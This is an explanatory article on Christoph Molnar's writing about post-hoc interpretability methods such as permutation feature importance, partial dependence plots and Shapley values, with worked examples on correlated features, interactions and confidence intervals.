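# Christoph Molnar on what post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models can and cannot reveal

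## What does a post-hoc explanation describe?

A machine-learning model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to data. It takes input variables, called features, such as the temperature or the day of the week, and returns a prediction, such as the number of bicycles that people in a city will rent that day. Some models have a form that a person can read and understand, but many of the most accurate ones do not. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and a neural network may carry out millions of multiplications for a single prediction. A post-hoc explanation is a description of a model that someone produces after training, often by changing the model's inputs and recording how its predictions change. Researchers use these explanations in fields from medicine to agriculture, and they disagree about how much one can conclude from them.

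Christoph Molnar, who wrote a standard text on these methods, came to them as a statistician. He did his doctoral research in the statistics department of LMU Munich, and his dissertation, *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), collects ten papers he wrote with co-authors. He started his book before he finished the doctorate. In January 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, *Mindful Modeler*, that he had begun it seven years earlier, and *Interpretable Machine Learning (Third Edition)* came out that March. According to his website, he is now writing a guide to tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on millions of datasets and make predictions for a new table without further training.

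### From the world to the explanation

In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the third edition, Molnar classifies methods by the stage at which they make a model interpretable. A model is interpretable by design if the training algorithm searches only among readable forms, such as linear regressions, decision trees or lists of if-then rules. He would call only the simplest models, such as a very short tree, "entirely interpretable", if he used the label at all. A person can still read each coefficient in a regression with hundreds of features, but can hardly grasp the model as a whole.

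Post-hoc methods are applied after a model is trained, so they leave the choice of model open. Some are model-specific and examine parts of one type of model, for instance by finding the images that a single neuron in a network responds to most. Model-agnostic methods use only inputs and outputs, so they work for any model. Molnar treats these boundaries as fairly loose. For example, few people would call a large ensemble of boosted trees readable, but limiting every tree to a single split makes it close to a readable additive model.

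People capture part of the world as data, an algorithm learns a model from the data, and an explanation describes the model. A model that is interpretable by design is its own description. Model-agnostic methods keep the explanation separate from the model, so an analyst can replace either the model or the method and keep the other. Because the explanation directly describes the model, it is informative about the world only if the model and the data are.

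### Four shared steps

Model-agnostic methods produce outputs as different as curves, rankings and sums. In 2020 Christian Scholbeck, Molnar and other co-authors showed that most of these methods follow the same four steps, which they named SIPA, for sampling, intervention, prediction and aggregation. The analyst draws a sample of data, changes something in it, runs the changed rows through the model, and summarizes the predictions as a number or a curve. In *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* (2023), Molnar compares this to playing a fighting game on a console by pressing buttons and watching what the character does. In his dissertation, he calls the results "descriptive statistics" of models and adds that they often come without any measure of uncertainty.

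An invented example illustrates the recipe. A kiosk owner has a model that predicts daily ice-cream sales, in boxes, as twice the hours of sunshine plus the number of school groups in town. The last two columns show what happens when the owner shuffles the hours of sunshine among the three days.

| Day | Hours of sun | School groups | Predicted boxes | Boxes sold | Shuffled hours | New prediction |
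|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 14 | 3 | 9 |

**Permutation feature importance (PFI)** is the rise in the model's error after such a shuffle. Leo Breiman introduced the idea for random forests in 2001, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici extended it to all models in 2019. For feature $j$,

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\bigl(y^{(i)},\hat f(\tilde x^{(i)})\bigr)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\bigl(y^{(i)},\hat f(x^{(i)})\bigr)$$

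where $\hat f$ is the model, $y^{(i)}$ the true outcome in row $i$, $L$ a measure of error, and $\tilde x^{(i)}$ the row with a shuffled value of feature $j$. With the absolute error as $L$, the kiosk model is off by 1 box on each day before the shuffle. Afterwards it is off by 7, 3 and 5, an average of 5, so the PFI of sunshine is 4. Since one shuffle can be a fluke, analysts repeat the procedure and average. The score has no direction: as Molnar notes in *Permutation Feature Importance*, it reveals how much a feature affects the error and leaves open whether more sunshine raises or lowers the prediction.

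**A partial dependence plot (PDP)** supplies the direction. The analyst sets one feature to the same value in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this along a range of values. The formula in Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* is

$$\hat f_S(x_S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f\bigl(x_S,x_C^{(i)}\bigr)$$

Here $x_S$ is the chosen value and $x_C^{(i)}$ are the other features of row $i$, which keep their actual values. If every day in the table had one hour of sun, the kiosk model would predict 5, 2 and 5 boxes, or 4 on average. At three hours the average is 8 and at five hours it is 12, so the plot is a straight line that rises by 2 boxes per hour of sun. More flexible models give less regular curves. In Molnar's example of a random forest that predicts bicycle rentals, the average prediction rises with temperature up to about 20 degrees Celsius, flattens, and dips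 slightly around 30.

**Shapley values** explain a single prediction. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game, and Molnar introduces them with the example of a shared taxi. Alice, Bob and Charlie ride home together for $51. Alone, Alice would pay $15. Adding her to a taxi with only Charlie in it costs $3 more, and adding her to one with Bob in it costs nothing more, because she and Bob live together. Alice's share is the average of what she adds to the fare over the six orders in which the three can board. She boards first in two of them, joins Bob alone in one, joins Charlie alone in one, and boards last in two, so she pays (2 × 15 + 0 + 3 + 2 × 0) / 6 = $5.50. The same calculation gives Bob $15.50 and Charlie $30, and the shares add up to the fare.

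Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko carried the idea over to the predictions of arbitrary models in 2010. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the machine-learning version the name SHAP, and it spread together with their free software. The features now play the part of the passengers. The proceeds to divide are the gap between one prediction and the average prediction:

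$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

There are $p$ features, and $S$ runs over every group of them that lacks feature $j$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. To find $v(S)$, one holds the features in $S$ at their values for the case in question, lets the rest vary as they do in a set of reference data, averages the predictions, and subtracts the overall average prediction. In Molnar's example, a model predicts a price of €300,000 for a flat, and its average prediction is €310,000. One possible attribution is +€30,000 for a nearby park, +€10,000 for the floor area, €0 for being on the second floor and −€50,000 for a ban on cats. These sum to −€10,000, the difference between the flat's predicted price and the average.

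### A linear model, and what to compare it with

For a linear model the long sum collapses. Let the prediction be $\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_px_p$. When feature $j$ joins a group, the terms of all the other features are the same before and after, so they cancel. What remains is the feature's own term at its actual value minus the average of that term. This difference is the same for every group, and so the weighted average over groups equals it too:

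$$\phi_j=\beta_jx_j-\beta_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j]$$

On day 3 the kiosk model predicts 13 boxes, 5 more than its average of 8. Sunshine has a coefficient of 2, and day 3 had 5 hours of it against a mean of 3, so it contributes 10 − 6 = 4 boxes. School groups account for the remaining 1. Sunshine's contribution of 4 is the difference between the prediction with day 3's sunshine and the prediction with average sunshine, whereas the effect of one additional hour of sun is 2 boxes.

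The explanation therefore depends on which average it uses. Suppose a linear model rates basketball talent and adds 2 points for each centimetre of height. A 200 cm player's height contributes 56 points relative to a general population with a mean of 172 cm, but only 2 points relative to professionals with a mean of 199 cm, even though the player and the model are the same. Molnar discussed this dependence in an April 2025 newsletter post subtitled "Or why height doesn't matter in the NBA".

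The effect also occurs in nonlinear models. *Explaining a simple OR function*, a notebook in SHAP's documentation, uses a model that predicts survival for anyone who is young or female, and therefore for a boy. If the reference data consist of people whom the model also predicts to survive, his youth receives +0.14 and his sex −0.14. If they consist of young women, both values are zero, because swapping in a young woman's age or sex never changes the prediction. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar considers this dependence useful because changing the reference data lets the analyst ask a different question about the same prediction. But it also means that a Shapley value is incomplete without its reference data.

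### Two correct answers about random noise

Two explanation methods can disagree completely about the same model and data without either being wrong. To create a case where the truth was known in advance, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, generated 20 features and a target as independent random numbers. No feature had anything to do with the target, so the best possible model would ignore them all and always predict the mean. The researchers then trained xgboost, a popular program for boosted trees, with its default settings on a small sample. It overfitted, building its trees around coincidences in the training data.

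PFI on fresh test data indicated that all 20 features were irrelevant. SHAP importance, which averages the size of a feature's Shapley values over many predictions, was clearly above zero for the features the model had come to depend on.

The PFI result follows from the set-up. The features are independent of one another and of the target, so shuffling a feature doesn't change the test set's statistical properties. The expected error therefore stays the same, and the model's predictions are as worthless as they were before. SHAP values are computed without the true outcomes. They reflect how predictions change when a feature changes, which happens even in an overfitted model. PFI is therefore the right method for finding which features help to predict the target, while SHAP is suited to finding which features drive this model's output.

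Molnar raised the same puzzle in the *Feature Importance* chapter of an early edition of the book. He trained a support vector machine, another type of flexible model, on 50 random features. Its mean absolute error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on test data, slightly worse than the 0.78 from always predicting the mean. He asked whether the importances should be zero or should reflect the model's dependence on the features. In the third edition, he instead advises analysts to compute PFI on unseen data, because on training data it can make irrelevant features look important. If they want to know what the model used, he recommends a measure that does not involve error. His chapter gives the example of a person who fears that others will manipulate the inputs and needs to know how far the output would move, regardless of the effect on accuracy.

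Molnar and colleagues therefore insist that analysts state their goal in detail before any analysis, which they say often does not happen. In *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar distinguishes three goals: improving a model, justifying it to others, and discovering something through it. Improving a model involves looking for shortcuts, such as the background snow that one image classifier used to tell wolves from dogs. Such a shortcut often raises test scores, so good scores do not expose it. Justification depends on the audience. An official who receives a forecast of low water supply wants reasons for that forecast before rationing water, while a regulator wants evidence about the model as a whole. As an example of discovery, Molnar cites a 2019 study in which researchers predicted almond yields with random forests and then extracted the contribution of fertiliser. In the noise simulation,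 a developer looking for faults would want the SHAP result, and a scientist looking for patterns would want PFI. Molnar includes himself among the researchers who had neglected goals, since his book had no chapter on them before the third edition.

### Which inputs matter, and how the model computes

Molnar and colleagues say the overfitted model "mechanistically" relies on noise. The word is apt if "mechanism" means which inputs the function responds to, and by how much. Changing the inputs and watching the outputs is a sound way to find that out. Molnar calls the relationship in a partial dependence plot causal for the model, though not necessarily for the real world.

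"Mechanism" can also mean the internal steps by which a model gets from input to output, and model-agnostic methods do not examine those. The dissertation distinguishes analysing a model's components from analysing its behaviour, and Molnar places these methods wholly in the second category. The kiosk model could be a formula, a lookup table or a neural network. If all three returned the same predictions, PFI, the PDP and the Shapley values would be identical for each, because the calculations use nothing from the model except its predictions.

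To predict the sex of penguins from body measurements, Molnar trained three logistic regressions, one per species, and in *Permutation Feature Importance* he treated them as a single black box. Shuffling body mass multiplied the error by 15.4. Species also came out as important, although none of the regressions uses it as a feature. It only determines which regression is applied to each penguin. The score correctly describes the behaviour of the whole model, since a penguin with the wrong species label goes to the wrong regression and gets a worse prediction. But one large model that weighs species along with everything else could have produced the same score, so someone would have to look inside the model to tell which kind it is.

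## What goes wrong when features are linked or interact?

To compute PFI, partial dependence plots or the common form of Shapley values, the analyst changes some features of a row and leaves the rest as they were. This does no obvious harm on the kiosk's data, because any number of school groups may visit on a sunny day. But in most data sets, features are linked. Temperature varies with season, income with age, and several blood values may all reflect the same inflammation. In a thread on correlated features, Molnar says such links are the rule and calls them a common enemy of most interpretation methods.

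### Predictions for rows that cannot exist

If a model uses people's age and weight, shuffling the weights to compute PFI can give a one-year-old an adult's weight, producing Molnar's example of a 100 kg baby. The model still returns a prediction, since a fitted function gives a number for any input. But the training data contained no such baby, so nothing in training pushed that number towards a sensible value. The analyst then averages the errors across all rows, and the error for this baby counts as much as any other. The explanation therefore rests partly on extrapolation, meaning predictions for combinations of inputs that are rare or absent in the training data.

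The same thing happens in a PDP. To find the average predicted walking speed at a height of 2 metres, the analyst sets everyone's height to 2 metres, even for people who weigh less than 50 kg. In *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, Molnar calls the assumption that features are independent the biggest issue with these plots.

In a small simulation in *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) drew two features whose sum never exceeds 1 and used the function $\exp(x_1+x_2)$ as the model. No real row can have a prediction above $e$, or about 2.72. But the PDP pairs high values of $x_1$ with values of $x_2$ that only occur when $x_1$ is low, and at $x_1=1$ the average is about 3.6. Over the right-hand quarter of the plot, the average prediction is higher than any prediction in the data.

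Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argued that analysts should not permute features that depend on one another. In a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, for example, shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. To measure the effect, they simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1 and the ninth a weight of 1.2. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions all ranked them correctly. When the first two features were linked with a correlation parameter of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked these two above the other three of equal weight, and often above the ninth, while the linear regressions kept the correct order.

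A second simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was correlated with $x_1$, so the real points lay along a diagonal. Shuffling moves points into the empty corners, such as large $x_1$ with small $x_2$. A decision tree can only predict there by averaging training points from elsewhere. Some trees in the forest use points from the upper end of the diagonal and others from the lower end, so the forest's prediction in the corner changes with $x_2$ even though the outcome does not. This makes $x_2$ look important. Neural networks have a different weakness. Their predictions vary much more from one fitted network to the next away from the data than near it.

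Hooker and Mentch proved that a feature's expected PFI under squared error in a linear regression depends only on its coefficient and its spread, regardless of how the features are correlated. Serious distortion of this kind therefore requires both linked features and a flexible model, a combination they rightly call very common. The journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021), makes the same diagnosis under a milder title.

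### True to the model or true to the data

Even where a model extrapolates perfectly smoothly, linked features leave a puzzle about what an explanation should describe. The following example is an invented illustration. Two features are always equal, and the model's prediction is 3 times the second minus 2 times the first:

$$\hat f(x_1,x_2)=3x_2-2x_1$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | With $x_1$ set to 1 | With $x_1$ set to 2 | With $x_1$ set to 3 |
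|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

On the real rows, the prediction rises by 1 whenever $x_1$ rises by 1. The PDP's averages are 4, 2 and 0, so its slope is −2. The PDP is a marginal method, meaning it changes $x_1$ regardless of its link to $x_2$. A conditional plot, which averages only over rows that have the chosen value of $x_1$, would run through 1, 2 and 3, with a slope of +1.

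Both curves are correct. The PDP is true to the model, since the function subtracts $2x_1$, and the conditional plot is true to the data, since rows with a larger $x_1$ get larger predictions. These phrases come from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), a paper about the same choice for Shapley values. On the last row of the table, the prediction is 1 above average. The marginal Shapley values are −2 for $x_1$ and +3 for $x_2$. The conditional values are +0.5 each, because either feature alone is enough to know the prediction, and each comes first in half of the orderings.

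The functions $x_2$, $x_1$ and $50x_2-49x_1$ all give the same predictions as the original model on every real row, so no accuracy test on those rows can show which coefficients are right. Yet their PDPs for $x_1$ have slopes of 0, 1 and −49. These differences matter only if the two features take different values, for example because a sensor fails or someone manipulates one input.

The conditional version has the opposite weakness, because it can give a feature credit for the effects of correlated features. If the model were $x_2$, the conditional plot for $x_1$ would still rise and $x_1$ would receive half the Shapley credit, although the model doesn't use it. In a less extreme case, Molnar and colleagues used the model $x_1-0.1x_2+x_3$ with a correlation of 0.978 between the first two features. The coefficient of $x_2$ is negative, but the conditional plot for $x_2$ rises clearly, because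 a larger $x_2$ nearly always comes with a larger $x_1$.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. They worked through one case in credit risk and one in biological discovery, and a different version did better in each. This seems right, because a bank that wants to know how its scoring formula would react to a changed entry is asking about the function, while a biologist looking for genes that carry information about a disease is asking about the data. Practice is still divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, whereas *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used SHAP program for tree models, default to the marginal one. An analyst who accepts a program's default may not realise that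 there is another version.

### Molnar's dilemma

Molnar describes a trade-off between marginal and conditional methods. Marginal methods extrapolate, while conditional methods avoid extrapolation but mix a feature's effect with the effects of related features. Someone who asks how temperature affects bicycle rentals usually wants the effect of temperature alone, not the combined effect of temperature, season and humidity.

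The blend also differs between methods. Conditional feature importance replaces a feature's values with ones that are plausible given all the other features, then measures how much the error rises. If another feature carries nearly the same information, the new value will be close to the old one and the error will barely rise. In the model $x_1-0.1x_2+x_3$, the first and third features have the same coefficient and the same PFI. But 96% of the variance of $x_1$ is predictable from $x_2$, so under squared error its conditional importance is only about 4% of its PFI. This low score does not mean that the model hardly uses $x_1$.

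In the pitfalls paper, Molnar and colleagues compared three importance scores on simulated data with a known causal structure. They set the coefficients of a linear model so that it used only the features $X_2$ and $X_3$. One of the scores was conditional SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide the model's overall predictive performance among the features.

| Score | Features it marked as relevant | What earns a feature a score |
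|---|---|---|
| PFI | $X_2$ and $X_3$ | The model uses it |
| Conditional importance | $X_3$ only | The model uses it, and it has information about the outcome that the others lack |
| Conditional SAGE | All features | It carries information that the model exploits, whether or not the model uses it directly |

Three analysts could thus report three different lists of important features for one model, all computed correctly. The disagreement is useful if the analysts know what each score measures. For example, they can conclude that the model uses $X_2$ but could replace it with information from the other features.

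Molnar even doubts that correlated features always have separate effects. Temperature and humidity are both products of the weather, and people put them in separate columns. He asks readers to imagine copying a column, training a model on both copies and interpreting each in isolation. The result would clearly be meaningless, and he considers correlated features a milder form of the same case. His chapter *Permutation Feature Importance* gives a similar example. A random forest predicts rain, and its most important feature is the temperature at 8 a.m. on the previous day. When the temperature at 9 a.m. is added to the data, some trees use one reading and some the other, and both end up in the middle of the ranking. Someone who could check only the top three features for measurement errors would now check neither reading. The ranking describes the forest correctly, but it no longer shows how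 much the forest's predictions depend on temperature.

The argument is strongest for features that are nearly copies of each other. Height and weight are linked too, but a person can gain weight without growing taller, so it makes sense to ask for the effect of weight alone. A separate effect is more artificial when one feature can't change without the other in the real world, and a correlation coefficient doesn't show whether it can.

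### Finding the links

An analyst has to know which features depend on one another before choosing a remedy, and the usual correlation coefficient can miss dependence because it only measures how closely the points follow a straight line. If $x_1$ takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and $x_2$ is its square, the correlation is exactly zero, although $x_1$ determines $x_2$ completely. Shuffling can then produce an impossible pair, such as $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 4$. Molnar and colleagues show a similar data set in which a correlation-based test does not detect the dependence, but a more general test, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, does. They recommend using at least one measure that detects non-linear links. Checking pairs of features may not be enough either, since a feature can depend on several others jointly.

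*TRIP* (2025) took a more direct approach, introducing a test that detects PFI scores made unreliable by extrapolation. PDPs need some care even when features are independent, because many programs draw them over evenly spaced values. For a skewed feature such as income, this puts many points in the gap between ordinary values and a few outliers. Molnar and colleagues advise using quantiles or values sampled from the data.

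### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to remove one of the linked features, which can make the model less accurate. Another is to transform the features into uncorrelated combinations, but the explanation then describes combinations that may have no everyday meaning. A third is to shuffle linked features as a group, which preserves the links within the group. This worked well in a study that predicted personality traits from 1,821 features of smartphone use, which researchers grouped into categories such as app usage and music consumption. Molnar often finds group analysis too crude, and it helps only if the group has a meaning a person can name.

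Hooker and Mentch prefer to retrain the model without the feature, or with a shuffled copy of it, and measure how much accuracy drops. The new model doesn't extrapolate, because it learns from the altered data. In a random forest trained on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high by the standard permutation score but low after retraining. Retraining takes computing time, and Molnar and colleagues also object, in the paper on dependent features, that the result no longer describes one fixed model. A low score after retraining means that other features can replace temperature, but the original forest may still rely heavily on temperature.

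**Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots** replace the PDP's large changes to a feature with small ones. The analyst divides the feature's range into intervals. For houses with about 30 square metres of living area, for example, the model predicts each price at 31 square metres and again at 29. The average difference is the local effect, and adding up the local effects from left to right gives the curve. This avoids predicting prices for unrealistic houses, such as one with ten rooms and 30 square metres. Taking differences also cancels the contribution of the number of rooms, which a conditional plot would mix in. In the invented example with two equal features, an ALE plot would fall with a slope of −2, like the PDP, because each small step in $x_1$ leaves $x_2$ unchanged. The steps stay near the data, but the curve is strictly valid only within each interval. Categories such as colours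 have no natural order along which to accumulate effects, and critics have found that the plots can look odd for simple linear models with interactions.

Molnar and his co-authors proposed their own remedy, the conditional subgroup method. To explain feature $j$, the analyst trains a decision tree to predict it from the other features. The tree divides the data into subgroups that are easy to describe and within which feature $j$ depends less on the other features. The analyst then computes an ordinary PFI or PDP inside each subgroup. PFI then swaps heavy people's weights only with those of other heavy people, and each PDP curve keeps its marginal meaning. Molnar and colleagues applied the method to a feature that was correlated with the outcome but had no effect of its own. The conditional plot sloped upwards, while the subgroup curves were flat and lay at different heights. The flatness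 showed that the feature had no effect, and the different heights reflected its correlation with the feature that did.

They also tested how well the method estimates conditional importance when the true value is known. In one scenario, a feature jumped between levels depending on two others. With 3,000 data points and ten features, the mean squared error was about 1 for the subgroup method, 145 for filling in values with a random forest, 627 for knockoffs (synthetic copies of the features) and 1,156 for ordinary PFI. In another scenario, where the feature was the sum of nine others plus noise, the subgroup method had an error of 900 or more, compared with 141 for the random forest. A tree approximates a linear relationship in steps, and with nine such relationships it needs far more splits than the data allow. More splits reduce extrapolation, but they leave fewer rows in each subgroup and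 make the subgroup descriptions longer.

Molnar's penguin example shows that shuffling a feature within groups helps but can still produce unrealistic data. In *Permutation Feature Importance*, he shuffles body mass within each species and finds that it matters greatly for determining the sex of Gentoo penguins, less for Adelies and much less for Chinstraps. But a Gentoo of 4,000 grams can still end up with a flipper of 230 millimetres. He says he is "a big fan" of the approach, which he helped to invent, because each group's score keeps its marginal meaning, whereas conditional importance is harder to interpret. Conditional importance also requires drawing a feature's values from its distribution given all the others, which he considers harder than the original prediction task. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) uses a generative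 model to draw these values, with a setting that moves the score between marginal and conditional importance.

### Effects that cancel out

An average can also mislead when all features are independent and no row is unrealistic. Two features interact if the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. For the pitfalls paper, Molnar and colleagues drew three independent features evenly between −1 and 1 and generated the outcome as

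$$Y=3X_1-6X_2+12X_2\,\mathbf{1}(X_3\ge 0)+\varepsilon$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(X_3\ge 0)$ is 1 if $X_3$ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. In the half of the data where $X_3$ is negative, the last term is zero and the outcome falls by 6 for each unit increase in $X_2$. In the other half, the slope is −6 + 12 = +6. The researchers trained a random forest on 1,000 such rows and drew its PDPs. The plot for $X_1$ correctly rose. The plot for $X_2$ was nearly flat because the two slopes average to zero, so a reader could easily conclude that $X_2$ has no effect.

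**Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves** show a separate line of predictions for each row. To draw a line, the analyst varies one feature and keeps the row's other features fixed. The PDP is the average of these lines. For $X_1$, the lines all rise in much the same way, so the average is a fair summary. For $X_2$, about half rise and half fall. Differences in slope can be hard to see if the lines start at different heights, so *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, a chapter in an earlier edition of Molnar's book, recommends shifting them to a common starting point.

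The ICE curves show that something interacts with $X_2$, but not what. A two-feature PDP, which shows the average prediction for each combination of $X_2$ and $X_3$, makes the switch at $X_3=0$ visible, but the analyst has to pick the right partner first. Such a plot also cannot show an interaction among three or more features. Regional plots automate part of the search by splitting the data where the curves differ most. Herbinger, a co-author of the pitfalls paper who developed such methods in a dissertation, warns that extrapolation can also make individual curves diverge. Like a one-feature PDP, ICE curves change one feature at a time, so when features are linked, some of the spread may come from rows with impossible combinations of values.

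Importance scores do reflect $X_2$, but they mix its separate effect, called the main effect, with its interactions. Suppose the formula itself is the model and we use squared error. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the expected error by 6, while shuffling either $X_2$ or $X_3$ alone raises it by 24. Shuffling $X_2$ and $X_3$ together also raises it by 24, because the same interaction is behind both scores. PFI includes that interaction in full in each score, so adding the scores would count it twice.

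Shapley values do add up, but they also hide the interaction. On a row where $X_2$ and $X_3$ are both 0.5, the two features together raise the prediction by 3. Neither changes the average prediction on its own, so each receives half of that, 1.5. A model that added 1.5 for each feature separately would give the same two values. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs a method designed for interactions. SHAP interaction values show the joint part separately. The H-statistic, which Molnar covers in *Feature Interaction*, measures how much of the variation in the predictions comes from the interaction. For $X_2$ and $X_3$ in this formula, the interaction accounts for all of the variation in their joint effect, because their single-feature plots are flat.

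## When does an explanation of a model say something about the world?

A partial dependence plot or an importance score describes a fitted function, but most people who compute one want to learn about loans, diseases or harvests. In the pitfalls paper, Molnar and colleagues write that an interpretation "can only be as good as its underlying model". They allow conclusions about the world as long as the model is a good enough approximation of the data-generating process, the real-world process that produced the data.

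They tested this on data for which they knew the truth. They drew three features evenly from an interval and generated the outcome as

$$Y=X_1^2+X_2-5X_1X_2+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and the third feature plays no part. Because the formula is known, so are the true PDPs. A linear model, which cannot represent the square or the product, had a high error on both training and test data, and its PDPs were straight lines. A random forest had a low training error and a much higher test error. It had overfitted, and its curves were jagged, above all at the ends of each feature's range. A support vector machine had a low error on both sets, and its curves came closest to the truth. An analyst who looked only at the training error would have had no warning about the forest.

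Test error is still only a relative guide, because in practice nobody knows the lowest error that any model could reach. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned everything there is to learn. A bad score is ambiguous too. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues point out in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) that the features may contain little information about the outcome, in which case even the best possible model predicts poorly.

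### Flukes

Even when a model generalizes reasonably well, its explanation depends on the rows that happened to be in the data. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome as the sum of nine features plus noise and added a tenth feature with no effect, so the true partial dependence plot for the tenth is flat. They trained a random forest on 100 rows. A single curve from this forest can suggest an effect, and the plot doesn't show how much the curve would change with other data. The researchers redrew it ten times with the same forest but different samples of rows, and then ten times with newly trained forests on new data. The first set of curves shows the uncertainty from averaging over a limited sample, which is enough for describing one particular forest. The second set also includes the uncertainty from training.

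Looking at many features makes a fluke more likely. If an analyst tests 50 irrelevant features at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{50}\approx 0.923$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature then has to pass at 0.1%, which brings the chance of at least one false finding back to just under 5%.

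In another simulation, the researchers used two features that mattered and up to 998 that did not. They tested the features with PIMP, which *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes as a heuristic. In PIMP, the analyst shuffles the outcome many times, retrains the model each time, and checks whether a feature's real PFI stands out from its PFIs on the shuffled outcomes. Without a correction, the number of irrelevant features that passed grew considerably as the researchers added more of them. With the Bonferroni correction, it rose only modestly, and the test still found both real features every time. When effects are weaker, however, the stricter threshold also rejects more features that do matter.

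### Error bars for explanations

A partial dependence plot (PDP) usually comes without the standard errors that a regression table lists beside its coefficients. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) set out to supply them in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process*. They first defined the target against which error is measured. Let $f(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$ be the true average outcome for each combination of features. The true PDP and the true permutation feature importance (PFI) are the results of applying the two methods to $f$ instead of to the trained model. An estimate can miss this target because the training algorithm is systematically wrong (bias), because it would have produced a different model from different data (learner variance), or because the analyst averages over a finite sample.

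To capture the last two, the analyst trains the model about 15 times on different parts of the data, computes the PDP or PFI for each fit, and averages. The spread between the fits gives a confidence interval. But all the fits draw on the same data set, so they resemble one another more than fits to fresh data would, and the spread is too small. The researchers borrowed a correction from Nadeau and Bengio, who had devised it for estimates of model performance:

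$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}=\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\bigl(\hat\theta_d-\bar\theta\bigr)^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of fits, $\hat\theta_d$ is the result from fit $d$, $\bar\theta$ is their average, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the training and test sets. With 15 fits, each trained on 63.2% of the rows, the added term makes the interval about three times as wide.

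The researchers checked how often the intervals contained their targets across 10,000 repetitions of each simulation. A 95% interval should do so 95% of the time. The table gives the results for a linear process and 100 rows, which they resampled with replacement.

| Model | PDP, uncorrected | PDP, corrected | PFI, uncorrected | PFI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 41% | 89% | 27% | 70% |
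| Random forest | 39% | 86% | 44% | 92% |
| Decision tree | 54% | 96% | 52% | 97% |

The correction is a large improvement, but many of the intervals are still too narrow. Refitting the model more than about 20 times doesn't solve this. The intervals hardly shrink further, and they contain the target less often, because refitting adds no information to the data.

The target in this check was the average result of the training algorithm, which equals the truth only if the algorithm is unbiased. A linear model fitted to a curved relationship would therefore get an interval around the wrong line. Molnar and colleagues prove that an unbiased algorithm gives an unbiased PDP. For PFI, their proof also requires squared error and the conditional version of the measure. Freiesleben and colleagues call unbiasedness a strong assumption that no one can test.

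Later work builds on this framework but does not remove that limit. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) extends it to SHAP importance and to data in which analysts have filled in missing values, and notes that the assumptions behind the variance correction often fail in practice. The R package described in *xplainfi* (2026) automates the refits and provides the corrected intervals, which are unavailable for a single fixed model.

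### Starting from the question

The intervals show how precisely an analyst has estimated a PDP, but not whether a PDP answers the analyst's question. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore reverse the usual order and begin with the question. They distinguish auditing a model, which calls for suspicion, from scientific inference, which requires enough trust in the model to learn from it. An auditor may want to know how the model treats impossible inputs, while a scientist needs properties of the model that correspond to something in the world.

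Their example is a researcher, Laura, who studies Portuguese schools and asks how pupils' mathematics grades relate to their grades in Portuguese. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Laura writes the question as a quantity, the average mathematics grade $Y$ given the Portuguese grade $X_p$, or $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_p]$.
2. She checks that the best possible model would be enough to answer it. Under squared error, that model returns the average outcome for every combination of features. Averaging its predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade gives exactly the quantity she wants.
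3. She picks the method that does this averaging, the conditional PDP.
4. She estimates the curve from her data. Some grades are rare, so she adds six copies of the data with the Portuguese grade shifted by up to three points, a choice that rests on her judgement of how noisy school grades are.
5. She computes confidence bands for the sample and for the training of the model.

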